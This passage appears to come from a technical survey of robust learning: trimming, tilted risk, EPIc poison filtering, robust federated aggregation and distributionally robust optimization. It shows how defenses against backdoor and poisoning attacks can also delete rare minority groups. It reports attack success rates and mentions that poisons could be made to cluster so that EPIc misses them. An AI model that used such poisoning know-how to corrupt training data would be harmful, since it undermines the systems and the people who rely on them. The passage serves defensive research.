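| 0 | None | 0.89 | 40% |
| 10% | Mislabeled | 0.54 | 53% |
| 20% | Mislabeled, one minority | 0.39 | 36% |
| 30% | Mislabeled, both minority | 0.23 | 0 |

Leaving out 10% is the right amount here because it removes the wrong label and gives the minority examples more influence. Leaving out 30% trains the model only on easy examples. The objective's value can't be used to choose $\tau$, because it falls whenever another example is removed.

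### Fit, drop, refit

Finding the best subset exactly is hard even for linear regression. Shen and Sanghavi approximate it by iterative trimming:

1. Train a model on all the examples.
2. Compute every example's loss and keep the share $1-\tau$ with the lowest losses.
3. Train again on the kept examples only.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for a fixed number of rounds.

Each round ranks all the examples again, so an example dropped in one round can come back in the next.

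The procedure depends on the first model fitting clean examples better than outliers, although it trained on both. Shen and Sanghavi found that this held early in training in four settings, including CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels and CIFAR-10 with 250 backdoor images. A large network eventually fits the outliers too, so they stop training in the early rounds before that happens. In their backdoor experiments, the method performed poorly without early stopping.

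Iterative trimming also needs $\tau$ to be at least as large as the share of outliers, which the developer usually doesn't know. Shen and Sanghavi set $\tau$ five percentage points above the true share to simulate a slightly wrong guess. In the ten-loss batch, $\tau$ would then be 15%, so trimming would keep eight examples and drop one of the two minority examples.

Iterative trimming recovers the clean examples it dropped only if training on the kept examples lowers the dropped examples' losses enough for them to return in the next round. A rare group can therefore be excluded permanently in the first round if the rest of the data provides little information about it, because its losses stay high.

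Trimming works well against ordinary label errors. When 30% of CIFAR-10 labels were systematically wrong, with all the errors in a class given the same wrong label, ERM reached 73.5% test accuracy, iterative trimming 87.1%, and training on only the clean examples 90.7%. Against a backdoor that put watermarked images into one class, trimming 2% of the data cut the attack's success rate from 97.5% to 0.1% in one case, while accuracy on ordinary images went from 90.32% to 90.31%. The 250 backdoor images made up 0.5% of the training set, so at least 750 of the 1,000 trimmed images were clean, and overall accuracy doesn't show which ones.

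Trimming too much can lower accuracy even without rare groups. On a small subset of the MNIST handwritten digits with 10% systematic label errors, ERM reached 92.4% accuracy. Trimming reached 92.7% when $\tau$ was five points too high and 90.6% when it was fifteen points too high.

### Why bounded poison has bounded influence

A short argument shows why trimming works against outliers of any size. Take any fixed model $\theta^\star$ and let $L^\star$ be its average loss on the clean examples. Suppose that $\tau\ge\varepsilon$, so that at least $(1-\tau)n$ examples are clean. The $(1-\tau)n$ clean examples that $\theta^\star$ fits best have an average loss of at most $L^\star$. The trimmed solution minimizes over all models and all subsets, so the average loss on its own kept set is also at most $L^\star$. That set contains at most $\varepsilon n$ outliers and therefore at least $(1-\tau-\varepsilon)n$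 clean examples. Since losses are never negative, the trained model's average loss on those clean examples is at most

$$\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau-\varepsilon}\,L^\star .$$

When $\tau=\varepsilon=10\%$, the factor is 1.125. The bound does not depend on the outliers' losses, so an attacker cannot loosen it by making those losses more extreme.

However, the bound leaves up to $\tau n$ clean examples uncovered, and these can include all of a minority group of that size. On Waterbirds, $\tau=1.2\%$ is enough to leave out all 56 waterbirds on land. The bound also doesn't prevent poisoned examples from staying in the kept set, because a model with a backdoor can fit both the clean and the poisoned examples.

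Whether a good fit on most of the clean data carries over to the rest depends on the data. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) states the condition in general form. The simplest case is estimating a mean. A poisoned dataset may be compatible with several clean distributions, any two of which differ in at most a share $2\varepsilon$ of their mass. Deleting that much from each leaves the same distribution. If such a deletion never moves the mean by more than $\rho$, both original means lie within $\rho$ of the mean of what remains, and so within $2\rho$ of each other. The attacker therefore cannot make the data equally consistent with two means further apart than that.

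For other losses, Zhu and colleagues require that the best model for the clean data still do well after any small share of that data is deleted. They also require that any model that does well on the remaining data do well on all the clean data. Whether a rare group violates the second requirement depends on how error is measured. A model that misclassifies every waterbird on land and nothing else violates it for worst-group error, but hardly at all for average error.

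Shen and Sanghavi's convergence theorem for linear regression with corrupted outputs relies on a similar condition, that every sufficiently large subset of the examples determines the parameters. Under this condition, each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, up to an error from measurement noise that more data does not remove. If some feature is nonzero only in a group smaller than $\tau n$, dropping that group removes all information about the feature, and the condition fails.

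They also analyze data that mix several components, each with its own linear rule. If $\tau$ is large enough that the kept examples are fewer than one component's members, and training starts close enough to that component's rule, iterative trimming converges to that rule and treats the other components as corruption. This is useful if the others are corrupt, but if one of them is a legitimate group with a different relation between inputs and outputs, the final model does not fit that group.

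Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for noisy labels on seven medical datasets in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*. Several of the methods train on the examples with the smallest losses, which can exclude a rare class whose correctly labeled examples have high losses. The methods did substantially worse when many labels were wrong and on datasets with real annotation errors, and Ma and colleagues name class imbalance as a persistent difficulty. Their improvement sets a separate selection threshold for each class.

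Comparing losses only within a class can help protect rare classes. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) gives conditions under which correct examples have smaller losses than incorrect ones with the same recorded label, and recommends selecting examples class by class, using each example's mean loss over training. This doesn't protect a rare group inside a common class. In CelebA, blond men would still be compared with blond women, whose average loss is less than half theirs.

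### One formula, either sign

Trimming makes an all-or-nothing decision about each example. Tilted empirical risk minimization replaces it with a smooth weight and uses the same formula for outlier robustness and for DRO. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, define the tilted risk for any nonzero number $t$ as

$$R_t(\theta)=\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{t\,\ell(\theta;z_i)}\Big).$$

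Its gradient is a weighted average of the examples' gradients, with weights

$$w_i=\frac{e^{t\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\ell_j}} .$$

The tilted risk gives more weight to high-loss examples when $t$ is positive and to low-loss examples when $t$ is negative. It approaches the ERM loss as $t$ approaches zero, the largest single loss as $t$ goes to infinity, and the smallest as $t$ goes to minus infinity. With cross-entropy, $e^{-\ell}$ is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, so each example's weight is proportional to that probability at $t=-1$ and to its inverse at $t=+1$.

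For positive $t$, the tilted risk is also a form of DRO:

$$R_t(\theta)=\max_{q}\Big\{\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\frac1t\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)\Big\},$$

where the weights $q_i$ add up to 1 and the second term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalizes moving away from equal weights. For negative $t$ the maximum becomes a minimum and the penalty changes sign, so training assumes the most favorable reweighting. The ten-loss batch gives these weights:

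| $t$ | Seven easy examples | Two minority examples | Mislabeled example | Tilted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 93.2% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 0.51 |
| 0 (ERM) | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 46.5% | 23.5% | 30.0% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 12.0% | 14.2% | 73.8% | 2.00 |

At $t=-1$ the mislabeled example gets almost no weight, but the minority examples lose two thirds of the weight they have under ERM. At $t=+1$ they also get less than under ERM, because nearly all the weight goes to the mislabeled example. Their weight peaks near $t=0.4$, at 23.5%, while the mislabeled example gets 30%. No value of $t$ gives the minority much more weight than ERM does, since the weight depends only on the loss and the mislabeled example has the highest loss.

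*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless lists handling outliers and promoting fairness at the same time among the method's uses. This involves tilting at two levels, within groups and between them, which requires group labels. Suppose the mislabeled example is in the minority group because of its wrong label. A tilt of −1 within each group reduces its weight to 4.5% of that group's total. A tilt of +1 between groups then gives the minority group 72% of the total weight, with 68% going to its two genuine examples and 3% to the mislabeled one. This works in the batch because the genuine minority examples have lower losses than the outlier. If a third of a group's labels were wrong and the model agreed with them, the tilt within the group would suppress the correctly labeled examples.

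Tilting also depends on how many examples the algorithm processes at once. With a single example, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the tilted risk is the ordinary loss. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan, 2025) restores the effect for streaming data by removing the logarithm, so each example has weight $e^{t\ell}$. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) proves error bounds for negative tilts when the loss has no upper limit, including when outliers shift the training distribution. The bounds apply to the tilted risk of the whole population and give no separate guarantee for a small group.

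### Filtering by gradients

Carefully designed poisons need not have a high loss. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) studied 500 clean-label poisons that the gradient-matching attack from *Witches' Brew* had produced in CIFAR-10. When the network was trained from scratch, only 8% of them were responsible for the attack's success. Dropping the highest-loss examples removed many clean images and missed most of these effective poisons.

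Their defense, EPIc (short for Effective Poison Identification), looks at gradients instead. Each effective poison starts as a different ordinary image and ends up with a gradient close to the target's. On the way it moves away from its own class, and the poisons take different routes, so early in training each is far from everything else. EPIc looks for such isolated examples as follows:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period, for instance 10 passes through the data.
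2. Within each class, select a set of medoids, which are central examples chosen so that every example has a medoid with a similar gradient. Between 10% and 30% of the data serve as medoids.
3. Assign each example to its nearest medoid and delete every medoid that attracted no other example.
4. Train on what remains for a few passes and repeat.

Unlike iterative trimming, EPIc never restores a deleted example. On CIFAR-10 it cut the success rate of the gradient-matching attack from 45% to 1%, and of a hidden-trigger backdoor from 79% to 12%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the defense could try to make poisons that cluster together, though they expect this to take a lot of computation.

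EPIc's procedure does not distinguish an isolated poison from an isolated correct example. To save time, it compares gradients with respect to the input of the network's last layer. For a two-class model, this gradient is one minus the probability of the recorded label, multiplied by a vector that is the same for every example with that label. All the examples of a class therefore lie on one line, and an example's position on it depends only on its loss. Most examples are fitted well and crowd together at one end, while the few badly fitted ones spread out over the rest. Waterbirds and CelebA have two classes, so an example there is isolated in gradient space when few others in its class have a similar loss.

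### What EPIc did to minority groups

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran EPIc on both datasets and tracked what it deleted. It eventually removed nearly all the poison and a similar share of the rarest group. Landbirds on water, which are about three times as common as waterbirds on land, were removed at a somewhat lower rate, and the large groups lost far fewer images.

To measure the damage, they compared EPIc as designed with two variants, one that protected the minority examples from deletion and one that deleted them as early as possible. The attack success rates in the table are for EPIc as designed.

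| Data and attack | Worst group, minority shielded | Worst group, EPIc as designed | Worst group, minority deleted early | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 50.7% | 0.1% |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation | 59.1% | 55.3% | 48.1% | 0.2% |
| Waterbirds, clean-label targeted | 50.2% | 43.5% | 44.3% | 13.3% |
| CelebA (10% sample), backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 34.8% | 0.1% |

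The clearest result is on CelebA, where sparing the minority raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points. The backdoor failed either way, with a success rate of 0.3% when EPIc spared the minority. The Waterbirds differences are weaker evidence. In the backdoor experiment the gap was 3.2 points, but the standard deviation over three runs of EPIc as designed was 6.0 points. With twice as much poison, the gap was 0.3 points.

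The gap between the shielded and the standard version also depends on the size of the dataset. It was 14.3 points on the 10% sample of CelebA, which contains only about 150 blond men, and it shrank to 9.2, 3.9 and 2.3 points when Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used 20%, 50% and all of CelebA. One likely reason is that a blond man is less isolated among 1,400 others than among 150. The 14-point gap comes from a group that is small in absolute numbers as well as in its share, so it may not hold for large datasets.

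These runs also lack an undefended model for comparison, so they do not show how much EPIc contributed to the near-zero attack success. They do show that attack success can be near zero without deleting the minority. A developer could not use the shielded version, because it requires knowing which examples are the minority. Running EPIc before JTT did not resolve the conflict either.

### Robust averaging in federated learning

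Federated learning raises the same problem with clients instead of individual examples. Many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train on their own data and send only model updates to a server, which averages them. A malicious client can send a harmful update, so robust servers replace the average. For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of the updates, while the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. SparseFed applies only the largest changes, which affected fewer than 5% of the parameters in these experiments.

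In an appendix, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared these rules with plain averaging in a simulation of 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round. The first three rows are for data spread evenly over the clients. In the last row, only 10% of the clients had any minority examples.

| Aggregation rule | Drop in worst-group accuracy | Drop in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 23.7 points | −0.2 points |
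| Trimmed mean | 45.7 points | 10.6 points |
| SparseFed | 42.7 points | 19.0 points |
| SparseFed, minority held by few clients | 55.1 points | 12.3 points |

The median is the most striking case, since average accuracy rose slightly while the worst group's fell by almost 24 points. The SparseFed figures are much less certain, with standard deviations above 20 points for the worst group. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites similar findings by Touat and colleagues that robust methods filtered out honest clients whose data were statistically rare.

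Robust aggregation rules can reduce the influence of large clients as well as small ones. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) trained models on real medical data from groups of four to six hospitals. The median and similar rules gave less influence to whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. On heart disease data, this was the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients, whose influence under the median was about half its equal share. On skin lesion images, it was the largest center, which had 53% of the data, and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) raised the smallest center's accuracy from 76.6% to 91.3%. A robust rule can thus help a small group if that group's updates are typical. Rare groups in Waterbirds and CelebA do badly because they are both small and unusual.

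### Average accuracy as a defense

Developers of poisoning defenses usually answer that the loss in accuracy is small. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman say their defense, EPIc, causes "only a slight decrease in the performance." Test accuracy didn't fall when they reused a pretrained network. When they trained from scratch, it fell from 95.0% to 90.3% in the run that cut attack success to 1%, and to 92.5% in a milder setting that left attack success at 2.3%. For a system that attackers are likely to target, closing a backdoor can be worth a few points of accuracy.

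A theorem shows that training with EPIc follows nearly the same course as training on all the data. The theorem bounds the total training loss, and the bound depends on how much the deletions change the overall gradient. A group with 1% of the examples usually contributes little to that gradient, so EPIc could delete the whole group and remain well within the bound.

Average test accuracy can also fail to reveal harm to a minority group. In the CelebA experiment it was 93.9% with the minority shielded and 94.0% without. A loss of 14.3 points on the 0.9% of portraits that show blond men lowers the average by only 0.13 points, and ordinary variation between training runs can hide a difference of that size.

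Average accuracy can also hide an attack that a defense makes worse. In one of Malkani's tests on the heart data, the malicious hospital sent updates within one standard deviation of the honest ones, and this was the mildest of the attacks by average accuracy. The worst-served honest hospital lost 0.3 points under plain averaging, which is within the margin of error, but 9.5 points under the median, which is supposed to protect against such a hospital.

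## Whether the adversary moves before or after training

DRO gives high-loss examples more weight and trimming leaves them out, but the two methods address problems that arise at different times. Contamination happens before the developer chooses a model, and distribution shift happens afterwards. Adding the developer's choice to the chain of distributions introduced earlier gives:

$$P\ \xrightarrow{\ \text{contamination}\ }\ P_{\text{train}}\ \xrightarrow{\ \text{sampling}\ }\ \hat P_n\ \xrightarrow{\ \text{model chosen, then shift}\ }\ P_{\text{test}}$$

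Here $\hat P_n$ is the finite sample that the developer receives. Blanchet and colleagues sort the causes of poor performance by their place in this chain. They put an unrepresentative sample and a changed environment after the model is chosen, because both cause harm when the model is applied to new data. Contamination comes before that choice, since the outliers are already in the dataset when training starts.

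This difference is easy to miss because the two fields share vocabulary. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Huber coined "distributional robustness" for methods that cope with outliers, though common forms of DRO do not cope with them.

### A maximum or a minimum over nearby distributions

Blanchet and colleagues describe both problems as games between the developer and an adversary called nature. In DRO, the developer sees a clean sample and commits to a model. Nature then picks the test distribution from an ambiguity set $\mathcal{B}(\hat P_n)$, knowing the model, so the developer prepares for the worst:

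$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{B}(\hat P_n)}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)].$$

In outlier-robust estimation, nature moves first and has to foresee the developer's response. The developer has the corrupted data in hand and can try to undo the damage. Let $\mathcal{R}(\hat P_n)$ be the set of distributions that the data might have followed before contamination. The developer picks one of them together with the model:

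$$\min_\theta\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal{R}(\hat P_n)}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)].$$

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) lists this second form under the name distributionally favorable optimization.

Trimming, for instance, uses the set of all weightings that give no example more than $1/((1-\tau)n)$. Minimizing the weighted loss over this set drops the share $\tau$ of examples with the highest losses. Maximizing it over the same set gives CVaR at level $1-\tau$, which drops the share $\tau$ with the lowest losses.

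The median also has the min-min form, by a result of Jiang and Xie that Blanchet and colleagues describe. Take squared loss, write $d_i=|\theta-x_i|$, and allow all positive weights with $\sum_i 1/w_i=n^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\Big(\sum_i d_i\Big)^2\le\Big(\sum_i w_i d_i^2\Big)\Big(\sum_i \frac1{w_i}\Big)=n^2\sum_i w_i d_i^2,$$

with equality when each weight is inversely proportional to the distance $d_i$. The smallest weighted loss is therefore $(\sum_i d_i)^2/n^2$, and the $\theta$ that minimizes the total distance to the data is the median. A point far from the rest gets a small weight because it is far away.

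The order of moves makes the min-min form plausible but doesn't prove that it works. Blanchet and colleagues present it mainly as motivation. In *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) object that the min-min form is "antithetical to a robust formulation", since the developer assumes the most convenient explanation of the data. They add that its supporters defend it indirectly, by showing that it reproduces procedures already known to be robust. The min-min problem is usually not convex, so it can be harder to solve than DRO.

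### Ten data points and two stories

Suppose a repair company records the daily calls to its emergency line. Nine days have 0 calls and one has 100. The company wants a single forecast $\theta$ and measures its error by squared loss.

ERM gives the mean, 10. Trimming 10% of the data drops the day with 100 calls and gives 0. CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ minimizes the average of the two largest losses, which gives 50. If $\theta$ is below 50, these losses come from the day with 100 calls and one of the other days, so the objective is $\tfrac12\big((100-\theta)^2+\theta^2\big)$, which decreases until $\theta$ reaches 50. Above 50, the two largest losses are both $\theta^2$, so the objective increases.

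The best forecast depends on how common days with 100 calls will be. The table lists the expected loss for three possibilities.

| Forecast | No future days at 100 | 10% at 100 | 50% at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming: 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| ERM: 10 | 100 | 900 | 4,100 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.2$: 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

In one scenario, the 100 calls came during a storm, and up to half the days next winter may be stormy. CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ matches this scenario exactly because it lets any day become up to five times as common, which raises the storm day's weight from 10% to as much as 50%. A forecast of 50 has the smallest worst-case loss.

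In the other case, a clerk typed 100 instead of 0. No future day will have 100 calls, so trimming the 100 is right, and a forecast of 50 would be wrong by 50 every day.

The ten numbers are the same in both stories, so the company can't choose a forecast by calculating from them alone. It could check a weather record or the clerk's original sheet to find out whether the storm was real. Even if it was, the company would still have to judge how common storms will be, since ERM does best if they stay as common as they were.

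### When the ambiguity set contains the clean distribution

A developer who suspects contamination might still choose DRO, on the following argument:

1. Contamination changed at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the data.
2. The ambiguity set contains every distribution that differs from the training distribution in at most a share $\varepsilon$.
3. The clean distribution is therefore in the set.
4. The worst-case loss over the set is at least as large as the loss on any member, including the clean distribution.

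If the ambiguity set contains the clean distribution, minimizing the worst-case loss minimizes an upper bound on the clean loss. This argument is valid apart from sampling error, which a slightly larger set can account for. Li and colleagues discuss a version of it for outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO, which also allows data points to move.

The share in the second step is the total variation distance, the fraction of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the repair company's data, take $\varepsilon=10\%$ and suppose a day can have between 0 and 100 calls. For forecasts below 50, the worst distribution has one quiet day moved to 100, leaving eight days at 0 and two at 100. The best forecast against it is 20, with a worst-case loss of 1,600.

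If the 100 was a typing error, the clean loss at 20 is 400. That is within the guarantee of 1,600, but ERM has a clean loss of 100 and trimming has a clean loss of 0. The two days at 100 contribute 1,280 of the 1,600. One is the clerk's mistake and the other is a copy of it added in the worst case.

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) explain this behavior in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* by splitting the total variation ball into two operations. Nature can delete a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, in which case it deletes the lowest losses, and the worst case is CVaR at level $1-\varepsilon$. Nature can also add a share $\varepsilon$ of new data, and it then adds copies of the worst possible point. The full ball allows both:

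$$\max_{Q:\ \mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}+\varepsilon\,\sup_z \ell(\theta;z).$$

With $\varepsilon=10\%$, the repair company's forecasts are:

| Distributions allowed | Forecast | Loss if the 100 is a typing error |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 10%, most favorable case (trimming) | 0 | 0 |
| Training data only (ERM) | 10 | 100 |
| Delete 10%, worst case (CVaR, $\alpha=0.9$) | 11.1 | 123 |
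| Add 10%, worst case | 19 | 361 |
| Delete and add 10%, worst case | 20 | 400 |

Under Huber's model the training data are clean data plus outliers, so deleting the right share recovers the clean distribution. The deletion set therefore contains it, and the developer can use CVaR at $\alpha=1-\varepsilon$ instead of the larger ball. This bounds the clean loss at 988 for a forecast of 11.1, which is only slightly better than the bound for ERM. Losses are never negative, so the clean loss is at most the ERM loss divided by $1-\varepsilon$, which is 900/0.9 = 1,000 at a forecast of 10.

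Li and colleagues propose two checks for any method that claims to handle both distribution shift and outliers. It should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no shift, and to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers. Enlarging the ambiguity set to cover contamination fails the first check, because without a shift it reduces to CVaR or something even more sensitive to outliers.

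Chan and colleagues point out that for losses without an upper limit, such as cross-entropy, the worst case over a total variation ball is infinite for any positive $\varepsilon$ if some inputs can make the model's loss arbitrarily large. All such models have the same infinite bound, so minimizing it gives no basis for choosing between them.

Choosing a better ambiguity set does not solve the problem either. Chan and colleagues consider procedures that turn a contaminated sample into a set of candidate distributions. The set must contain the clean distribution with probability approaching 1, for every possible clean distribution and every contamination up to a given level. They prove that any such procedure, if it responds continuously to the data, returns a set at least as large as the set of all distributions reachable from the sample in two steps, one allowing for sampling error and one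 for contamination.

The set is large because the requirement covers every possible clean distribution, including one in which 10% of days really do have 100 calls. Without assumptions about what clean data look like, the developer has no grounds for rejecting even the most extreme points, which affect the loss most. Chan and colleagues note that containing the clean distribution is sufficient but not necessary for DRO to perform well. Smaller divergence balls can also have guarantees, though these typically need extra conditions on the losses.

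### Admitting only well-behaved distributions

Zhu and colleagues keep the maximum and change the set. They assume that the clean distribution belongs to a family $\mathcal{G}$ of well-behaved distributions, and they let nature choose only from that family:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{G},\ \mathrm{TV}(Q,\hat P_n)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)].$$

The four-step argument still works, because the clean distribution is in $\mathcal{G}$ by assumption and within distance $\varepsilon$ of the data. But nature can no longer use extreme points to inflate the worst case.

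The repair company might know that no genuine day is more than 10 calls from the long-run mean. This example allows negative values to keep the arithmetic symmetric. The recorded data break the rule, since their mean is 10 and one day is at 100. Any distribution that obeys the rule and is within 10% of the data must leave out the 100, which uses up the whole 10%. The other 90% of its mass therefore stays at 0, and the moved 10% can be no further than 11.1 from zero. The best forecast is 0, with a worst-case loss of 12.3, compared with 1,600 for the unrestricted ball.

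Zhu and colleagues show that the guarantee is meaningful in general. One can pick the member of $\mathcal{G}$ closest to the data and use the parameters that are best for it. The worst-case loss of these parameters is at most the loss that can arise from confusing two members of $\mathcal{G}$ within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. For mean estimation, this bound is small if $\mathcal{G}$ contains only distributions whose means barely move when one deletes a small share of the data. With unlimited data, the restricted min-max estimator is optimal in their framework.

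The total variation distance between a continuous distribution and a finite sample from it is always 1, the largest possible value, so Zhu and colleagues use a weaker distance for finite samples. It compares only the probabilities of certain threshold events, such as a weighted sum of the inputs exceeding some value. They mostly analyze the closest-member estimator, for which finite-sample bounds are easier to prove.

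The min-min form also works with such a family. Blanchet and colleagues use results of Zhu and colleagues to show that, for light-tailed data, minimizing over well-behaved distributions near the sample estimates the mean with the best possible dependence on contamination, sample size and dimension. So the order of moves does not by itself determine whether to take a maximum or a minimum. Both forms resist outliers if the assumption about clean data is strong enough to exclude them.

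Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the other direction. Suppose the clean data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and 30% of the observed data come from a second normal distribution centered 5 units away. Under a strict coverage requirement, their smallest set of candidate means consists of two separate intervals. One contains the true center, and the other contains the center of the outliers, in case the clean data are the smaller cluster and the sample happened to include too few of them. The set excludes the points in between and the extreme distributions that made the unrestricted worst case infinite. For symmetric one-dimensional families of this type, the set is never wider than an interval built from Huber's classical estimator.

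A set made of separate pieces is hard to optimize over, and Chan and colleagues call their set generally intractable under such assumptions. They also leave open whether the assumptions are realistic. For a single measurement, a physical limit or a known error distribution can justify $\mathcal{G}$. For photographs or text, nobody has a comparable description of clean data.

If the storm was real, the rule that every genuine day lies within 10 calls of the mean is false, so the clean distribution is outside $\mathcal{G}$ and the bound of 12.3 does not apply. The forecast is still 0, and its expected loss is 1,000 if storms stay as common as before and 5,000 if they come on half the days. The same can happen with a rare group if $\mathcal{G}$ describes only the common groups.

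### Clean training data and contamination in use

Chen and colleagues study the case in which a worst-case treatment of contamination is appropriate. They assume that the training data are clean and that the test distribution follows Huber's model, so the contamination enters after the developer has chosen a model. In the repair company's case, if all ten days are genuine and up to 10% of future days may have any number of calls up to 100, the right forecast is the 19 in the table.

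Their ambiguity set is a credal set, a term from the theory of imprecise probability for a closed, convex set of plausible distributions. Allowing all of Huber's contamination would again make the worst case infinite for unbounded losses, so they confine it to a region that holds most of the data, which they call the bulk. The method works as follows:

1. Split the training data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to define a score for each data point, such as its distance from the mean scaled by the spread in each direction.
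3. Use the scores of the $m$ points in the second part to find a threshold below which at least a share $1-\gamma$ of the clean distribution lies, with confidence $1-\delta$. The points below the threshold form the bulk.
4. Minimize $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the average loss within the bulk plus $\varepsilon$ times the largest loss that any point in the bulk could have.

The third step adds a safety margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$ to the required share. With 1,000 points and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3%, so the method cannot certify a bulk that leaves out less than 4.3% of the distribution. The largest loss in the fourth step has a simple formula for linear models with common losses, so the optimization is fast.

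The bulk limits what the guarantee covers. Contamination outside the bulk adds a term to the bound that depends on how heavy the tail of the loss is in deployment, which the developer cannot observe beforehand. The developer also cannot estimate $\varepsilon$ from the clean training data, because the contamination has not happened yet. Chen and colleagues choose $\varepsilon$ by validation.

The first experiment matches the assumptions most closely. A seller orders stock for five products before knowing the demand, and between 0 and 20% of the test cases come from demand spikes that are absent from the training data. When the test data included spikes, the new method had the best trade-off between average cost and its variability. Without spikes, large values of $\varepsilon$ made the method too cautious, though it did about as well as the alternatives at its best setting.

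The second experiment trains a house-price model on the eastern half of California and tests it on the westernmost fifth. The new method's average error was about $107,000, compared with $123,000 for Wasserstein DRO, $127,000 for ERM and $130,000 for CVaR. The contamination model describes this change of region only loosely, so the result supports the method more than the theory behind it.

The third experiment combines the method with group DRO on CivilComments. The objective is $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the worst group's average loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the largest loss in the bulk. All models are linear classifiers on a fixed encoding of the text, so their accuracy is lower than that of large language models on the same data.

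| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| CVaR | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| $\chi^2$-DRO | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Group DRO, bulk only | 76.8% | 45.3% |
| Group DRO with contamination term | 82.8% | 51.6% |

Training group DRO on the bulk alone made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the contamination term. Chen and colleagues approximate this term by a smooth version of the largest loss in each training batch. That is safe only if the training labels are correct, because a mislabeled comment with ordinary wording stays in the bulk, which they define from the comments alone. In the ten-loss batch, adding the largest loss to the ERM objective with $\varepsilon=10\%$ raises the mislabeled example's weight from 10% to 19%.

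## Worst-case training on mislabeled and poisoned data: the experiments

With settings meant to protect the minority group, CVaR and $\chi^2$-DRO gave the one mislabeled example in the ten-loss batch between a third and all of the training weight. A batch of ten is too small to tell how much this harms a real model. In experiments, the harm has ranged from almost nothing to a backdoor that worked 97.7% of the time. The harm depended heavily on which group the bad examples were in and how hard they were to fit.

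### Accidental label errors

Zhai and colleagues tested DRO on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It has 5,049 training examples, and race and sex define four overlapping groups (white, other, male and female). They trained a small neural network with ERM, CVaR and $\chi^2$-DRO and tracked its average and worst-group accuracy on test data. Both DRO methods did worse than ERM on both measures, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Their losses fell steadily on both training and test data, so the optimizer was working. Zhai and colleagues suspected that outliers already in the data were the cause.

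To check, they trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this with a fresh model on the rest. Five rounds removed 1,000 examples, about a fifth of the data. On the remaining 4,049, both DRO methods were stable and did well.

This doesn't prove that the 1,000 records were wrong. Zhai and colleagues selected them by loss, which DRO also uses to assign weight, so removing them would probably have stabilized DRO even if every record had been correct but unusual. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure can remove good examples and miss outliers.

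They then flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned set, about 810 records. This experiment is better evidence because they knew which labels were wrong. ERM lost only a little accuracy, while both DRO methods got much worse and became unstable again.

The jumps probably occur because the worst examples keep changing. A model that has learned the true pattern has its highest losses on the flipped labels, so if $\alpha$ is 20% or less, CVaR then trains only on wrong labels. Fitting these labels raises the loss on correct examples with similar inputs, until the correct examples make up the worst fraction and training on them moves the model back toward the true pattern. CVaR's selection also fluctuated on Waterbirds, where no labels were deliberately flipped.

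JTT avoids these swings by fixing its error set once, but that set also includes mislabeled images. Suppose someone flips 10% of the Waterbirds labels at random, and the first model classifies birds purely by background. It then misclassifies about 455 mislabeled images from the two common groups and about 216 correctly labeled images from the two rare ones. JTT repeats the whole error set, so about two thirds of the images it repeats are mislabeled.

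Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, describe this problem for methods that retrain only a network's last layer. They explain that training the first model with a loss function that resists label noise does not fix it, because a model that ignores the wrong labels still disagrees with them, and that disagreement puts the mislabeled examples in the error set. The SELF method worsens the problem by keeping only the misclassified examples with the highest losses, which are the most likely to be mislabeled.

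### Poison in the upsampled set

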